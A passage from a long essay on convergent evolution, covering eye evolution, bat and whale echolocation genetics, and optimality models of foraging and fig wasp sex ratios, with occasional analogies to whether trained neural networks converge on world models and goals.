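To convert the 1,829 steps of 1% into generations, Nilsson and Pelger assumed that individuals typically differ from the average by about 1% in the trait, that successful parents exceed the average by a hundredth of that, and that their offspring inherit half of the advantage. The change per generation is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or 0.005%. Solving 1.00005ⁿ = 1.01¹⁸²⁹ gives *n* ≈ 364,000 generations. At one generation a year, the eye takes less than half a million years to evolve.

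Gregory (2008) notes in *The Evolution of Complex Organs* that this work is a theoretical model, though people often describe it as a simulation. It contains no population or random mutations, and it assumes that the light-sensitive cells, pigment and transparent tissue already exist. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* reports preliminary support for the figure when the model's settings vary, but adds that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye and leaves out the nerves that make it useful. The conclusion would still hold if the true time were a hundred times longer, because that would be about 36 million years, and animals have existed for more than 500 million.

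The most important assumption here is that selection constantly favours more spatial detail. It seems not to do so in every lineage, since nearly all animals should otherwise have sharp eyes by now. Nilsson (2022), in *The Evolution of Visual Roles*, finds eyes that provide spatial resolution in only about a third of animal phyla, the major groups of animals, and most of these eyes are less than half a millimetre across. Only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods have made full use of vision that can pick out and identify objects. Such vision needs a large brain as well as a good eye, and both use a lot of energy. So lineages seem to converge on sharp camera eyes only if they start with a light-sensitive patch and have a way of life in which seeing detail is worth the energy.

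### Squid eyes and vertebrate eyes

A squid's eye looks much like a fish's from the outside. The table compares their parts, drawing on Nilsson's work and *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues, 2025).

| Part | Vertebrates | Squid and octopuses |
|---|---|---|
| Overall form | One chamber with an iris, a lens and a retina | The same |
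| Retina | Light crosses several layers of cells before reaching the photoreceptors | Light reaches the photoreceptors directly |
| Photoreceptors | Hold their pigment in modified cilia, which are hair-like structures | Hold their pigment in microvilli, which are finger-like folds of the cell surface |
| Electrical response to light | The voltage inside the cell becomes more negative | The voltage inside the cell becomes less negative |
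| Lens proteins | Crystallins, some of which are also stress proteins | Crystallins from two other families, both related to enzymes |
| First processing of the image | Nerve cells in the retina | The optic lobes of the brain |

Lenses show that different materials can serve the same function. A lens needs a lot of dense, transparent protein, and many proteins are suitable. Each lineage recruited proteins that already had other functions. The bobtail squid now has 193 copies of the gene for one of its two kinds of lens protein.

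The squid retina has none of the intermediate nerve cells that process the signal in a vertebrate retina. Gavriouchkina and colleagues sorted 98,537 individual cells from bobtail squid into types by which genes were active, and found only four types of retinal cell, two of them photoreceptors. The adult optic lobe, by contrast, contained 26 major cell populations, 22 of them nerve cells.

About a century ago, the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal called the outer layer of the optic lobe the "deep retina", because its arrangement of cells reminded him of the inner layers of a vertebrate retina. The squid data give this idea some molecular support. Gavriouchkina and colleagues detected a small signalling molecule, FMRF-amide, in the retina, but found the cells that make it only in the optic lobe, so the lobe probably sends signals back to the eye. In vertebrates, similar feedback within the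 retina makes each photoreceptor's response depend on its neighbours, which sharpens contrast. The squid's feedback might do the same, but nobody knows its function yet.

The cells are mostly different. When Gavriouchkina and colleagues compared squid cells with cells from a chicken's retina, the nerve cells grouped mainly by species and by the chemical they use to signal, though a few resembled each other across species. The team suggests that the common ancestor already had two types of photoreceptor and two populations of nerve cells, from which much more elaborate systems evolved in both lineages.

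### *Pax6* and deep homology

The gene *Pax6* helps build eyes in vertebrates, insects and cephalopods. Researchers have made extra eyes grow on flies and frogs by switching on this or similar developmental genes in the wrong place. Some biologists concluded that all eyes descend from a single ancestral eye. If so, the camera eye would be much weaker evidence of convergence.

McCune and Schimenti (2012) explain in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* why a shared gene doesn't imply a shared ancestral organ. *Pax6* is older than the split between vertebrates and cephalopods, and each lineage separately came to use it in its own camera eye. Another old gene, *Distal-less*, helps to build butterfly eyespots, starfish tube feet and the limbs of land vertebrates, and no one thinks these descend from the same organ. Nilsson adds that *Pax6* is active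 at several stages of development, so its original job may have been to mark out part of the nervous system, a photoreceptor cell or an eye.

Animal eyes still share a deep homology. All animal vision uses opsins, a family of light-sensitive proteins, and Nilsson concludes that light sensing with opsins arose only once. Every lineage that evolved an eye therefore started with much of the same equipment, so these cases don't show how often eyes would evolve without opsins, and they are poor evidence about how easily light-sensitive cells arise. The chamber and the lens came later and separately, so the repeated evolution of eyes is good evidence about what selection does with light-sensitive cells.

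Counting shared genes doesn't settle how independently two eyes evolved. Yoshida and Ogura (2011), in *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye*, identified 5,707 genes that seemed to be active in the eyes of squid and octopuses but not in those of scallops or the nautilus, a cephalopod with a pinhole eye. Of these, 1,571 had a match among genes active in vertebrate eyes. But the genes included unusually many for general tasks that every cell has to do, such as making proteins, so the count is little evidence of genetic convergence unless we know how many matches to expect without it.

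Jellyfish allow a better comparison, because they evolved eyes at least nine times. Picciani, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression*, studied a moon jellyfish, a box jellyfish and a hydromedusa, whose eyes evolved separately. In each species they looked for genes more active in the eye-bearing tissue than in the tissue around the mouth and stomach. Of 2,682 genes that all three species have in a single copy, only 19 were more active in the eye-bearing tissue of all three. For gene families, an overlap as large as the one they found would arise by chance about one time in six.

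The active genes shared more functions across species than chance would predict, including light detection. But on average only 24% of the genes behind a shared function had a close relative that was also more active in another species' eye tissue. The exceptions included opsins and other parts of the ancient light-sensing machinery, though the three species mostly use different opsins. Picciani and colleagues describe a shared toolkit with mostly lineage-specific additions. They had small samples and no replicates for the box jellyfish, so they probably missed some similarities. The tissue also contained much besides eyes. Even so, the eye-bearing tissues differed more between species than the mouth tissues did, as one would expect if the eyes had separate origins.

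### Compound eyes and lost eyes

Insects and crustaceans mostly see with compound eyes, made of many small units, each with its own lens. Compound eyes have a wide field of view and are very sensitive to motion, as *Advanced visual components inspired by animal eyes* notes, but a camera eye of the same size can see finer detail. Nilsson explains how both types could have evolved. An animal with one simple pigment cup can improve its vision by adding either more receptors inside the cup or more cups. Flatworms have done both, and at that stage neither is much better. The difference becomes large only once lenses evolve, because a compound eye has to divide its space among many tiny lenses.

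By then a lineage may be unable to switch, because intermediate designs would probably give worse vision than either. If so, an early difference that hardly mattered at the time determined which kind of eye it got. This is a clear case of contingency within convergence, since selection repeatedly produced eyes that form images, but the starting point influenced which kind.

Eyes also disappear when they are no longer useful. The Mexican tetra, a small freshwater fish, has normal eyes in rivers, but many cave populations are blind. Their embryos start to grow eyes, which then degenerate. Several of these populations evolved blindness independently, through partly different mutations. Crosses between fish from different caves sometimes produce young that can see, because each parent supplies working versions of genes that are defective in the other. Biologists still debate how much of the loss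 came from selection against tissue that takes a lot of energy to maintain, and how much from eye-damaging mutations that selection no longer removed.

Something similar happened in fan worms, clams and chitons, which sit still or move very slowly. Nilsson describes how these animals reduced the eyes their ancestors used for finding their way, then evolved new light sensors elsewhere, such as on the tentacles or along the edge of the shell, instead of restoring the old eyes. The new sensors warn them of approaching danger and use different molecules from the old eyes.

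### Eyes in simulated evolution

In *What if eye...?* (2025), Tiwary, Young and colleagues, including Nilsson, reran evolution with different tasks in artificial agents, which biologists can't do with animals. Each agent inherits the number and position of its eyes and the number of photoreceptors in each. Its neural network then learns a task from scratch through trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). The designs of the best-scoring agents shape the next generation. Every run started from variants of an agent with one eye and one photoreceptor.

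In one task, agents had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, most had seven small eyes spread around the body, each with four photoreceptors. In the other task, agents had to find a "food" sphere among "poison" spheres that differed only in the orientation of a fine surface pattern. These agents evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 photoreceptors each. The results, from five runs of each task, fit Nilsson's argument that navigation needs only coarse vision, while recognizing objects needs much sharper vision.

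Tiwary and colleagues then fixed the layout of the food-finding agents' eyes and let only the pupil evolve. The pupil shrank almost to a pinhole, and performance levelled off because too little light got in. After 30 generations, they also let the agents evolve the shape and light-bending power of a transparent element in the eye. Performance fell at first, because most random shapes scatter light. Over the following generations, the element became a focusing lens and the pupil widened again. By generation 130, the agents could find food reliably, while agents without lenses found it only by chance.

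Only the task differed between the first two experiments, so they are good evidence that the task can determine the type of eye. They are weaker evidence that these eyes would evolve unaided, because the researchers chose which features could vary. A real lineage has to evolve transparent tissue before that tissue can form a lens. The maze agents' eyes also looked more like those of strepsipterans, a group of parasitic insects, than like ordinary compound eyes. Tiwary and colleagues suspect that the simulation leaves out whatever makes compound eyes so successful.

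The simulation is also relevant to whether machine learning would produce the same structures as natural selection, because its artificial selection process arrived at eye designs like those of animals when it faced similar demands. But an evolutionary search produced those designs, and gradient descent trained only the networks that used the eyes.

### Levels of description

Eyes have converged strongly in function and overall form, but much less in their wiring and genes. Optics requires a lens to sit at the right distance in front of the retina, so any lineage that evolves a sharp single-chambered eye will arrive at roughly the same shape. But optics does not determine which proteins make up the lens, or whether image processing begins in the eye or in the brain.

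Whether we should expect world models to converge therefore depends on how we define them. If any internal state that supports prediction counts, a world model is defined by its function, and function is where eyes converged most strongly. The theorems on capable agents also concern function. Wentworth's stricter standard, which requires separate parts for modelling and search, concerns form. Eyes converged in form because light allows few workable layouts. Nobody has shown that prediction restricts the layout of a brain or a neural network in the same way.

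Goals are harder to classify as function or wiring. Steering towards an outcome is a function, but whether the goal can change while the world model stays the same depends on how the parts connect. Two animals might chase prey equally well, one using a separate internal state that represents what to chase and the other using reflexes that link the sight of prey directly to pursuit. Only the first has a goal representation. The convergence of eyes gives little reason to expect separate goal representations to recur.

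It also suggests that researchers could easily miss a structure by looking in the wrong place. An anatomist who had studied only vertebrates might search a squid's retina for the nerve cells that first process the image, find none, and conclude that squid do without this processing, when the cells are in the optic lobe. Similarly, a researcher who finds a world model in one layer of a trained network and then checks only that layer in other networks could miss world models in different layers.

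## Echolocation in bats and toothed whales

Echolocation is the use of echoes to locate objects. Bats evolved it in air, and toothed whales, the group that includes dolphins, porpoises and sperm whales, evolved it separately in water. Echolocation is another good test case because, as with eyes, physics determines what it requires. In 2013, biologists reported widespread matching changes in the genes of bats and dolphins, which they mistakenly linked to echolocation. Two years later, two other teams found about as many matches between bats and cows, which don't echolocate.

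### How echolocation works

An animal can judge how far away an object is from the delay between its call and the echo. The sound travels there and back, so the distance is half the delay times the speed of sound. An object one metre away returns an echo after about 5.8 milliseconds in air and 1.3 in water, where sound travels more than four times as fast. The animal can judge direction by comparing the echo at its two ears, and motion by comparing one echo with the next. If one echo from a moth takes 5.8 milliseconds and the next takes 5.2, the moth is about 10 centimetres closer. Some bats also detect motion by making long calls at a constant pitch, because a moving target shifts the pitch of the echo.

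Small objects reflect sound well only if its wavelength is short, and so its frequency high. Wilson, Wahlberg and colleagues (2013), in *Ultrasonic predator–prey interactions in water*, put the minimum frequency at 5 to 15 kilohertz for most of the prey that bats and toothed whales hunt. Yet most species in both groups call at between 15 and 150 kilohertz, mostly above human hearing. This is probably because higher frequencies make it easier to form a narrow beam, which puts more sound on the target and produces fewer stray echoes. *Range-dependent flexibility in the acoustic field of view of echolocating porpoises* mentions a proposal that this advantage was the main reason both groups evolved such high-pitched calls.

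Intense sounds are harder to make in air than in water. Bats partly compensate with longer calls, but a typical whale click still carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as a bat call. Wilson and colleagues estimate that bats detect prey 3 to 10 metres away and toothed whales 15 to 325 metres away. Most species in the two groups call at similar rates, even though whales wait for more distant echoes. Sound travels faster in water, so an echo from 40 metres away reaches a whale about as quickly as an echo from 9 metres away reaches a bat.

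Bats and toothed whales use different anatomy to echolocate. Most bats call with the larynx and send the sound out through the mouth or nose. Dolphins force air past "phonic lips" in their nasal passages (*Non-auditory, electrophysiological potentials preceding dolphin biosonar click production*). The clicks then pass through the melon, a fatty organ in the forehead, and leave as a forward beam. Bats catch the echoes with external ears, whereas in toothed whales the lower jaw and the fat around it conduct the echoes to the ear (*Sound Reception in the Yangtze Finless Porpoise*).

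Their hunting behaviour is much more alike. As they move from searching for prey to approaching it and trying to capture it, both groups generally call faster and more quietly. Just before capture, they produce a "buzz", a rapid series of quiet calls that gives frequent updates on the prey's position. *Wild bats briefly decouple sound production from wingbeats* reports that a bat's buzz calls have, on average, a thousandth of the energy of its search calls. Toothed whales reduce the intensity of their clicks at least a hundredfold when they are about a body length from the prey. Whales' loud clicks probably help them detect prey from farther away. The drop in intensity near prey is evidence against an older idea that the loud clicks stun it, and similar clicks also failed to stun fish or squid in the laboratory.

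Bats and toothed whales converged in function and behaviour but not in the organs that make the sound. Both call faster as they approach prey, but we can infer little from this about whether either animal plans its pursuit, because an animal that simply called again as soon as each echo arrived would also call faster as it got closer.

### How many times did echolocation evolve?

Some birds also echolocate, but more simply. Brinkløv, Fenton and Ratcliffe (2013), in *Echolocation in Oilbirds and swiftlets*, count at least 16 such species and several separate origins. These birds use clicks that humans can hear to reach their nests in dark caves. The clicks reveal less detail than most bats' calls. *Oilbirds produce echolocation signals beyond their best hearing range* notes that biologists know of no bird that hears much above 10 kilohertz, so fine echolocation may require a mammal's ear.

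Shrews, tenrecs and soft-furred tree mice also echolocate, and *Evidence for echolocation in Asian shrew moles* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) adds shrew moles to the list. The researchers placed 16 shrew moles on a raised disc in the dark, with a lower platform beneath one of its eight sectors. The animals spent 31% of their time in the sector above the platform and 12% in each neighbouring sector. They lost this preference when the researchers plugged their ears, and regained it when hollow tubes replaced the plugs. Tying their tongues stopped both their clicks and the preference. Liu and colleagues conclude that echolocation evolved at least six times in mammals. Most other moles burrow and have no external ears, so they probably don't echolocate.

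Nobody is sure whether laryngeal echolocation evolved once or twice in bats. Old World fruit bats don't echolocate with the larynx, though a few click with their tongues. Horseshoe bats do use the larynx, and they are more closely related to Old World fruit bats than to most other echolocating bats. So either laryngeal echolocation evolved twice, or it evolved once and fruit bats lost it. *Repeated evolution of similar phenotypes* reports that some hearing genes make all the echolocating bats look like a single group, and that later studies found evidence for one origin followed by a loss. *Echoes through time* (Greville, Hou and colleagues, 2024) discusses *Vielasia*, a 50-million-year-old fossil bat that belongs just outside the group containing all living bats. Its measurements suggest that it echolocated with its larynx. This favours a single origin, although *Vielasia* could have evolved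 the ability separately.

Xu (2021), in *Genome-wide convergent analyses and transgenic evidence reveal a single origin*, also argues that echolocation evolved only once in bats. Xu reasoned that if the ancestor of all bats echolocated, its hearing genes should share more changes with those of dolphins. This works only if matching changes in hearing genes reliably indicate echolocation, and it is far from obvious that they do.

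### Prestin and the genome-wide claim

The best genetic evidence concerns prestin, a protein in the outer hair cells of the inner ear. These cells amplify faint sounds by rapidly changing length, and prestin drives the movement. Experiments on mice suggest that it makes hearing about a hundred times more sensitive, according to *From the ultrasonic to the infrared*. Biologists can build a family tree from a single protein by grouping the species whose versions are most alike. *Convergent sequence evolution between echolocating bats and dolphins* (2010) reports that a tree built from prestin places dolphins among the echolocating bats, although dolphins are more closely related to cows. It also reports evidence that natural selection drove the shared changes.

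Laboratory tests have since linked some of these changes to what the protein does. *Parallel sites implicate functional convergence of the hearing gene prestin* (2014) reports that echolocating mammals share a shift in how prestin responds to voltage, and that a change at position 7 in the protein chain accounts for it. A change at position 384, shared by toothed whales and constant-pitch bats, accounts for a second shift. Both properties correlate with high-frequency hearing across mammals.

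In *Genome-wide signatures of convergent evolution in echolocating mammals*, Parker, Tsagkogeorga and colleagues (2013) looked for the same pattern in 2,326 genes from 22 mammals. For each position in each protein, they compared how well the data fitted the accepted family tree and false trees that grouped the echolocators together. They reported signs of convergence in nearly 200 genes. Support for the false tree joining bats and dolphins was also stronger in 21 hearing genes than in randomly chosen ones. They concluded that convergence was widespread and that natural selection commonly drove it. In Science News' *Many genes in dolphins and bats evolved in the same way*, the biologist David Pollock warned at the time that the team's simulations could not distinguish changes that helped echolocation from changes with no noticeable effect.

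As a control, Thomas and Hahn (2015), in *Determining the Null Model for Detecting Adaptive Convergence from Genomic Data*, ran the same comparison on the cow, which doesn't echolocate but is related to the dolphin and as distantly related to bats. They searched 6,400 genes for positions where both lineages had changed to the same amino acid, a building block of proteins. They found such matches in 1,372 genes between an echolocating bat and a dolphin, and in 1,951 genes between the bat and the cow.

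Of the 105 genes that Parker and colleagues had linked to the senses or echolocation, 22 (21%) had matches between bat and dolphin, and 22 had matches between bat and cow. Among all genes, the proportions were 21% and 30%. A small effect is still possible, because the sensory genes matched less often than average between bat and cow but not between bat and dolphin. Thomas and Hahn also found that only 19 of the 117 genes ranked highest for bat–dolphin convergence had any matching change in their data. The rest could have ranked highly because a protein can fit a false tree better for reasons other than matching changes.

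Zou and Zhang (2015) independently reached the same conclusion in *No Genome-Wide Protein Sequence Convergence for Echolocation*. Convergence between echolocators was generally no stronger than between comparable animals that don't echolocate, even in the 29 hearing-related proteins they checked. However, a later comparison, *Evolutionary Basis of High-Frequency Hearing in the Cochleae of Echolocators*, found stronger convergence among echolocators than in equally distant controls, but did not find it concentrated in hearing genes.

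The evidence for convergence in prestin has held up through the dispute. *WGCCRR* (2024), which presents a tool for finding convergent changes, notes that experiments have confirmed the importance of several individual changes despite the lack of a genome-wide signal. *Evolutionary sparse learning with paired species contrast reveals the shared genetic basis* (2025) builds in controls by pairing an echolocating bat with a fruit bat and a dolphin with a sheep, then looks for features that separate the echolocators from their relatives. Prestin and several other hearing proteins ranked among the highest in a search of 14,509 protein alignments.

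A position-by-position search may miss other similarities. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Tool ACEP to Unravel Molecular Mechanisms* (2025) describes work led by Zhengting Zou, co-author of one of the 2015 reanalyses. Zou's team used AI models trained on protein sequences to compare overall features, such as three-dimensional structure, and found known and new candidates for convergence between bats and toothed whales.

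### How much similarity to expect by chance

Suppose two lineages start with the same million protein positions and each changes at a random 50,000 of them. About 2,500 positions will have changed in both. If each change is equally likely to produce any of the other 19 amino acids, the lineages will match at about 130 of these positions without any shared selection pressure. If only four alternatives work at each position, they will match at about 625. This is why Thomas and Hahn compared the number of matches with the number of positions where both lineages had changed to different amino acids. Across pairs of mammals the two numbers rise together, and the bat and the dolphin fit the trend.

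Bodies can match by chance too. Stayton (2008), in *Is convergence surprising?*, simulated traits that drift up and down at random along a family tree. The simulations could produce as much convergence as Stayton found in measurements of real lizard skulls, including similar skulls in separate plant-eating lineages. Chance matches are more common when there are many species and few traits. If ten independent traits are each equally likely to be high or low, two species have a one in 1,024 chance of matching on all of them. But 50 species make 1,225 pairs, so at least one complete match is likely. The lizards may still have adapted to eating plants, but the amount of similarity alone can't show that they did.

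Two lineages may share more similarities than chance predicts for reasons unrelated to the trait under study. *Adaptive molecular convergence is pervasive across deep time* reports that, in jellyfish, genes associated with eyes often underwent convergent selection in species that have no eyes. Selection can favour the same change in two lineages for reasons nobody has thought of. Comparing them with animals that lack the trait helps to avoid attributing such changes, or chance similarities, to the trait.

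Selective reporting makes the problem worse. A biologist who finds the same unusual change in bats and dolphins can publish it, but one who compares a hundred other features and finds no match may never mention them. Readers then see the matches without knowing how many comparisons it took to find them.

### What a sound convergence claim needs

A sound claim needs a count of independent origins, a count of lineages that faced the same demand but did not converge, and a null model.

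The number of independent origins depends on whether the claim is about echolocation in general or hunting by echolocation. Echolocation of some kind evolved at least six times in mammals and several more times in birds. But only toothed whales and bats that call with the larynx use it to track prey, so hunting by echolocation has two or three known origins, depending on whether it evolved once or twice in bats. Deep homology makes independent origins harder to count, as it did for eyes, and shared training data does the same for AI models.

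Failures to converge are harder to count, because someone has to decide which lineages faced the same demand. *The brain limit* points out that seals hunt in the same seas as dolphins but use their eyes and whiskers. Among prey, at least six orders of insects evolved ears that can hear bats, but only one subfamily of fish, the shads and menhaden, seems able to detect toothed whales' ultrasound. Wilson and colleagues suggest that fish faced weaker pressure, since toothed whales are only one of many dangers to fish, while bats do nearly all the hunting of flying insects at night. Hearing ultrasound underwater also requires a specialized gas-filled chamber connected to the sensory cells. Most fish are therefore weak evidence against convergence, but leaving them out would make ultrasonic hearing look like a more reliable response to echolocating predators than it is.

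The null model should come from real comparisons wherever possible, because simulations can leave out factors that make unrelated lineages alike. The cow, which doesn't echolocate, provided this comparison for bats and dolphins. The equivalent for a structure inside a neural network would be a similar network trained on a task that doesn't require that structure.

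## Patch leaving and sex ratios in optimality models

An animal could have good eyes and echolocation without planning anything, so evidence about planning has to come from what animals choose to do. Behavioural ecologists have used optimality models to predict such choices since the 1960s, including how long a bird should search a bush and how many sons a wasp should have. Some of the predictions come close to what animals do, which could mean either that the animals work out the answer or that they follow a simple rule that usually gives it.

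### Building an optimality model

A modeller first lists the animal's options, such as staying in a berry bush for one minute, two minutes and so on. The modeller then picks a currency, or stand-in for fitness, such as energy gained per minute. Finally, the modeller specifies the constraints, which determine how much of the currency each option yields. For the bush, they include how quickly the berries run out and how far away the next bush is.

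Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) applies this method to an animal that feeds in patches. Each patch yields food more and more slowly as the animal uses it up, and travelling to the next patch takes *T* minutes and yields nothing. If a stay of *t* minutes yields *g*(*t*) units of food and all patches are alike, the animal's long-run average rate of gain is

*R*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*)

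This is highest where its derivative is zero, which gives

*g*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*)

The left side is the animal's current rate of food gain, and the right side is its average rate, including travel time. So the animal should leave when its current rate has fallen to the highest long-run average rate it can achieve. Staying longer in the patch raises the average until that point and lowers it afterwards.

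Suppose a bush holds *G* berries and a bird has eaten *Gt*/(*t* + *h*) of them after *t* minutes, where *h* is the time it takes to eat half. If the next bush is *T* minutes away, the bird averages *Gt*/((*t* + *h*)(*t* + *T*)) berries per minute, which is highest when it stays for √(*hT*) minutes. If *h* is 4 and *T* is 9, the bird should stay for 6 minutes and eat 60% of the berries. If *T* is 36, it should stay for 12 minutes and eat 75%.

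A bird that leaves a bush slightly too early or too late loses little food. When the next bush is 9 minutes away, the best time to stay is 6 minutes, but a bird that stays for 4 or 9 minutes still eats at 96% of the best possible rate. Selection for exact timing may therefore be weak.

Diet models use similar reasoning. A predator should eat a small item only if it yields more energy per minute of handling than the predator could average by ignoring it and looking for something better. Say a large beetle yields 10 units of energy and takes 2 minutes to eat, while a small one yields 2 units and takes 1 minute. If the predator finds a large beetle after every 2 minutes of searching, it can average 2.5 units a minute on large beetles alone, so it should ignore the small ones. If it has to search for 8 minutes, it averages only 1 unit a minute and should eat both. *Putting ecology back into optimal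 foraging theory* notes that Robert MacArthur drew the general conclusion that predators should be less selective when prey is scarce. The model also predicts, more surprisingly, that the number of small beetles doesn't affect whether they are worth eating.

In 2001, Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed tests of diet models. They found that the models generally work well for prey that stays still, such as seeds and clams, but often fail for prey that moves. A predator's diet then depends on which prey it can catch as well as which it would choose.

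### How well the patch model predicts

For a male dung fly, a female is a kind of patch. The longer he copulates with her, the more of her eggs he fertilizes, but each extra minute adds less and delays his search for another female. Geoff Parker used this reasoning to predict how long males should copulate. *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) reports that real males stopped about 14% earlier than predicted, which is close for a model that leaves out almost everything else in a fly's life.

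Nonacs reviewed tests of the theorem's numerical predictions and found 26 studies in which he could tell whether animals stayed too long, left too early or did neither. The animals missed the predicted optimum in 23 of these studies, and in 19 they mostly stayed too long. Bluegill sunfish, for example, stayed on average between 4% and 157% longer than predicted. In one laboratory study of starlings, however, 11 of 12 birds matched the prediction. Many studies also supported the theorem's qualitative predictions, such as that animals should spend longer in better patches.

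If the model were only imprecise, animals would leave too early about as often as too late, so Nonacs argued that it omits something important. Nonacs simulated foragers that could starve or meet a predator. Some patches hid a predator, so the longer a forager had survived in a patch, the more likely the patch was to be safe. The risk of meeting a predator fell from 10% in the first time period to under 2% by the tenth. Moving to another patch carried a 5% risk of death on the way, and the forager then faced the risk of a new patch. The best strategy took hunger and danger into account, and it consistently kept foragers in patches longer than the theorem predicts.

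On this explanation, the animals do well when measured by a currency that is closer to fitness than energy per minute is. But many of the studies took place in laboratories without predators, so danger can explain those results only if the animals were still as cautious as they would be in the wild. Staying a little too long would then be a rule of thumb that makes sense in the wild but not in the laboratory.

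### Changing the model after a misfit

Nonacs's explanation changes the currency after the original one failed. Biologists have argued for decades about whether such changes are legitimate. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked what they called adaptationism. According to Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins in *Adaptationism*, the critique was that biologists treated an organism as a collection of separate traits, each the solution to some problem, and too easily accepted any plausible story about what a trait was for. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that some traits are by-products of selection on others. They called these traits spandrels, after the spaces that necessarily form between arches placed side by side. They also argued that an animal's development may be unable to produce the best design.

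John Maynard Smith replied that optimality models already include such limits, because the modeller has to specify which options are available. He also said that biologists have to assume optimality, and that they test a particular idea about what a behaviour is for. He and Parker thought biologists could use the models to learn about the constraints on evolution, but not to prove that selection produces optimal animals.

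Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, objected that the theory is impossible to refute, because if a behaviour isn't optimal for one purpose, a biologist can always find another for which it is. One of their examples was Richard Cowie's 1977 experiment with great tits, which stayed in patches longer than predicted. Cowie had assumed that travelling and searching used about the same amount of energy. When he included the difference, his new predictions no longer differed significantly from the data, and he concluded that the birds foraged optimally. Pierce and Ollason argued that he should have measured the energy used in each activity first. They compared such amendments to the epicycles that astronomers once added to circular orbits around the Earth, which made the predictions accurate although the theory was wrong.

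Stearns and Schmid-Hempel (1987), in *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted*, replied that most of this critique misunderstood both optimization theory and scientific method. They accepted some of the later points on the list, particularly about the difficulty of analysing foraging behaviour. Nonacs and Dill later defended the approach, arguing that it generates several hypotheses that biologists can test against one another.

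Both sides have a point, because an amendment can be a good hypothesis even if the misfit that prompted it doesn't support it. Suppose the bird in the earlier example stays for 8 minutes instead of 6 when the next bush is 9 minutes away. One biologist might conclude that berries are harder to find than assumed, so that *h* is about 7 minutes instead of 4. Another might suggest that the bird rests for 7 minutes on each journey, so that *T* is 16. Both amendments fit the observation. But if the next bush is 36 minutes away, the first predicts a stay of 16 minutes and the second a stay of about 13. The biologists can find out which is right by moving the bushes or by watching whether the bird rests.

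The argument from biology to AI requires more than that these models be useful. Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins distinguish *empirical adaptationism*, the view that selection is so powerful and constraints so few that selection alone largely predicts how organisms turn out, from *methodological adaptationism*, the view that looking for good design is the best way to study organisms. Methodological adaptationism could be true even if most traits were far from optimal. Only empirical adaptationism would let us predict what a selection process will produce just from knowing what it selects for. Orzack and Sober, in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, add that evidence that selection had an important influence on a trait doesn't show that the trait is optimal. They knew of only two sets of studies that had made this distinction.

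### Sex ratios in fig wasps

The sex ratios of fig wasps are often cited as some of the best evidence that selection can produce finely adjusted behaviour. One or more females enter a fig, lay their eggs and usually die there. Their offspring mate inside the fig, and then the young females fly off to find other figs while most males never leave. A mother's sons therefore compete for mates with each other and with the sons of any other mothers in the same fig. If she is the only mother, extra sons are wasted because they can only take matings from their brothers.

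In 1967, William Hamilton worked out the proportion of sons that selection should favour under these conditions, which biologists call local mate competition. Suppose *n* mothers lay the same number of eggs in a fig. One produces a proportion *x* of sons, and each of the others produces a proportion *r*. She passes on her genes through her own daughters, a proportion 1 − *x* of her clutch, and through the young females that her sons mate with. Her sons make up *x*/(*x* + (*n* − 1)*r*) of the males, so on average they get that share of all the matings. Adding the two contributions gives her success:

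*W* = 1 − 2*x* + *nx* / (*x* + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The ratio is stable when no mother can do better by departing from what the others do. Setting the derivative of *W* with respect to *x* to zero and then putting *x* = *r* gives

*r* = (*n* − 1) / 2*n*

Two mothers should each produce 25% sons, and four should produce 37.5%. As the number of mothers grows, the proportion approaches one half. The formula gives zero for a single mother, but she needs a few sons to mate with her daughters and to cut a way out of the fig. Accounting for inbreeding and the way wasps inherit their sex lowers the predictions slightly, to about 21% for two mothers.

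The general pattern fits well. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical observed values of about 10% sons for one mother, 25% for two and 40% for four. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) reviewed data on 25 species. The proportion of sons fell in only two of the 33 data sets that included figs with two mothers, and in one of the 25 that included figs with three.

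Allen Herre extended Hamilton's formula to species in which the number of mothers varies from fig to fig. If a species usually has one mother per fig, its wasps are more inbred, and the extended formula predicts fewer sons for any given number of mothers. Some data, including Herre's, support this prediction. Herre also found that wasps adjust their sex ratios more precisely to the numbers of mothers their species often encounters. Selection can't do much to improve a response that wasps rarely need. If the wasps calculated the best ratio from the number of mothers, we would have less reason to expect them to do worse in unusual cases.

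Greeff and Kjellberg think that enthusiasts have exaggerated how closely the numbers fit. On average, the proportion of sons is 1.5 percentage points below the prediction for two mothers and 4.3 points below it for three. They discuss about ten possible explanations, including fights between mothers, higher mortality among male larvae, and figs in which researchers mistook two wasp species for one. Each is plausible for some species, and researchers can check most of them directly. But with so many explanations, Pierce and Ollason's worry applies to wasps as well as to great tits. The data are also mostly averages, and a group of wasps could have the right average even if no individual produced the right ratio.

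Greeff and Kjellberg's calculations suggest why the general pattern is more reliable than the details. A lone mother who produces 10% sons instead of 50% has 80% more daughters. But if two mothers each lay 210 eggs and one has the ideal 45 sons, the other loses at most a thousandth of her reproductive success by having between 42 and 48. In a large population, selection can still favour such small improvements, but only if conditions stay constant, and the best number of sons changes with how many eggs the other mother lays.

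### Rules of thumb

A wasp can come close to Hamilton's ratios without knowing how many other mothers there are. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, let females of five species lay eggs for one hour and then killed them with ether. Between 66% and 70% of these eggs were male, compared with 14% to 21% of the eggs females laid over their whole lives. The wasps lay most of their sons first. When several mothers share a fig, they get in each other's way and compete for places to lay, so each lays fewer eggs. The eggs they don't lay would mostly have been daughters, so the proportion of sons rises.

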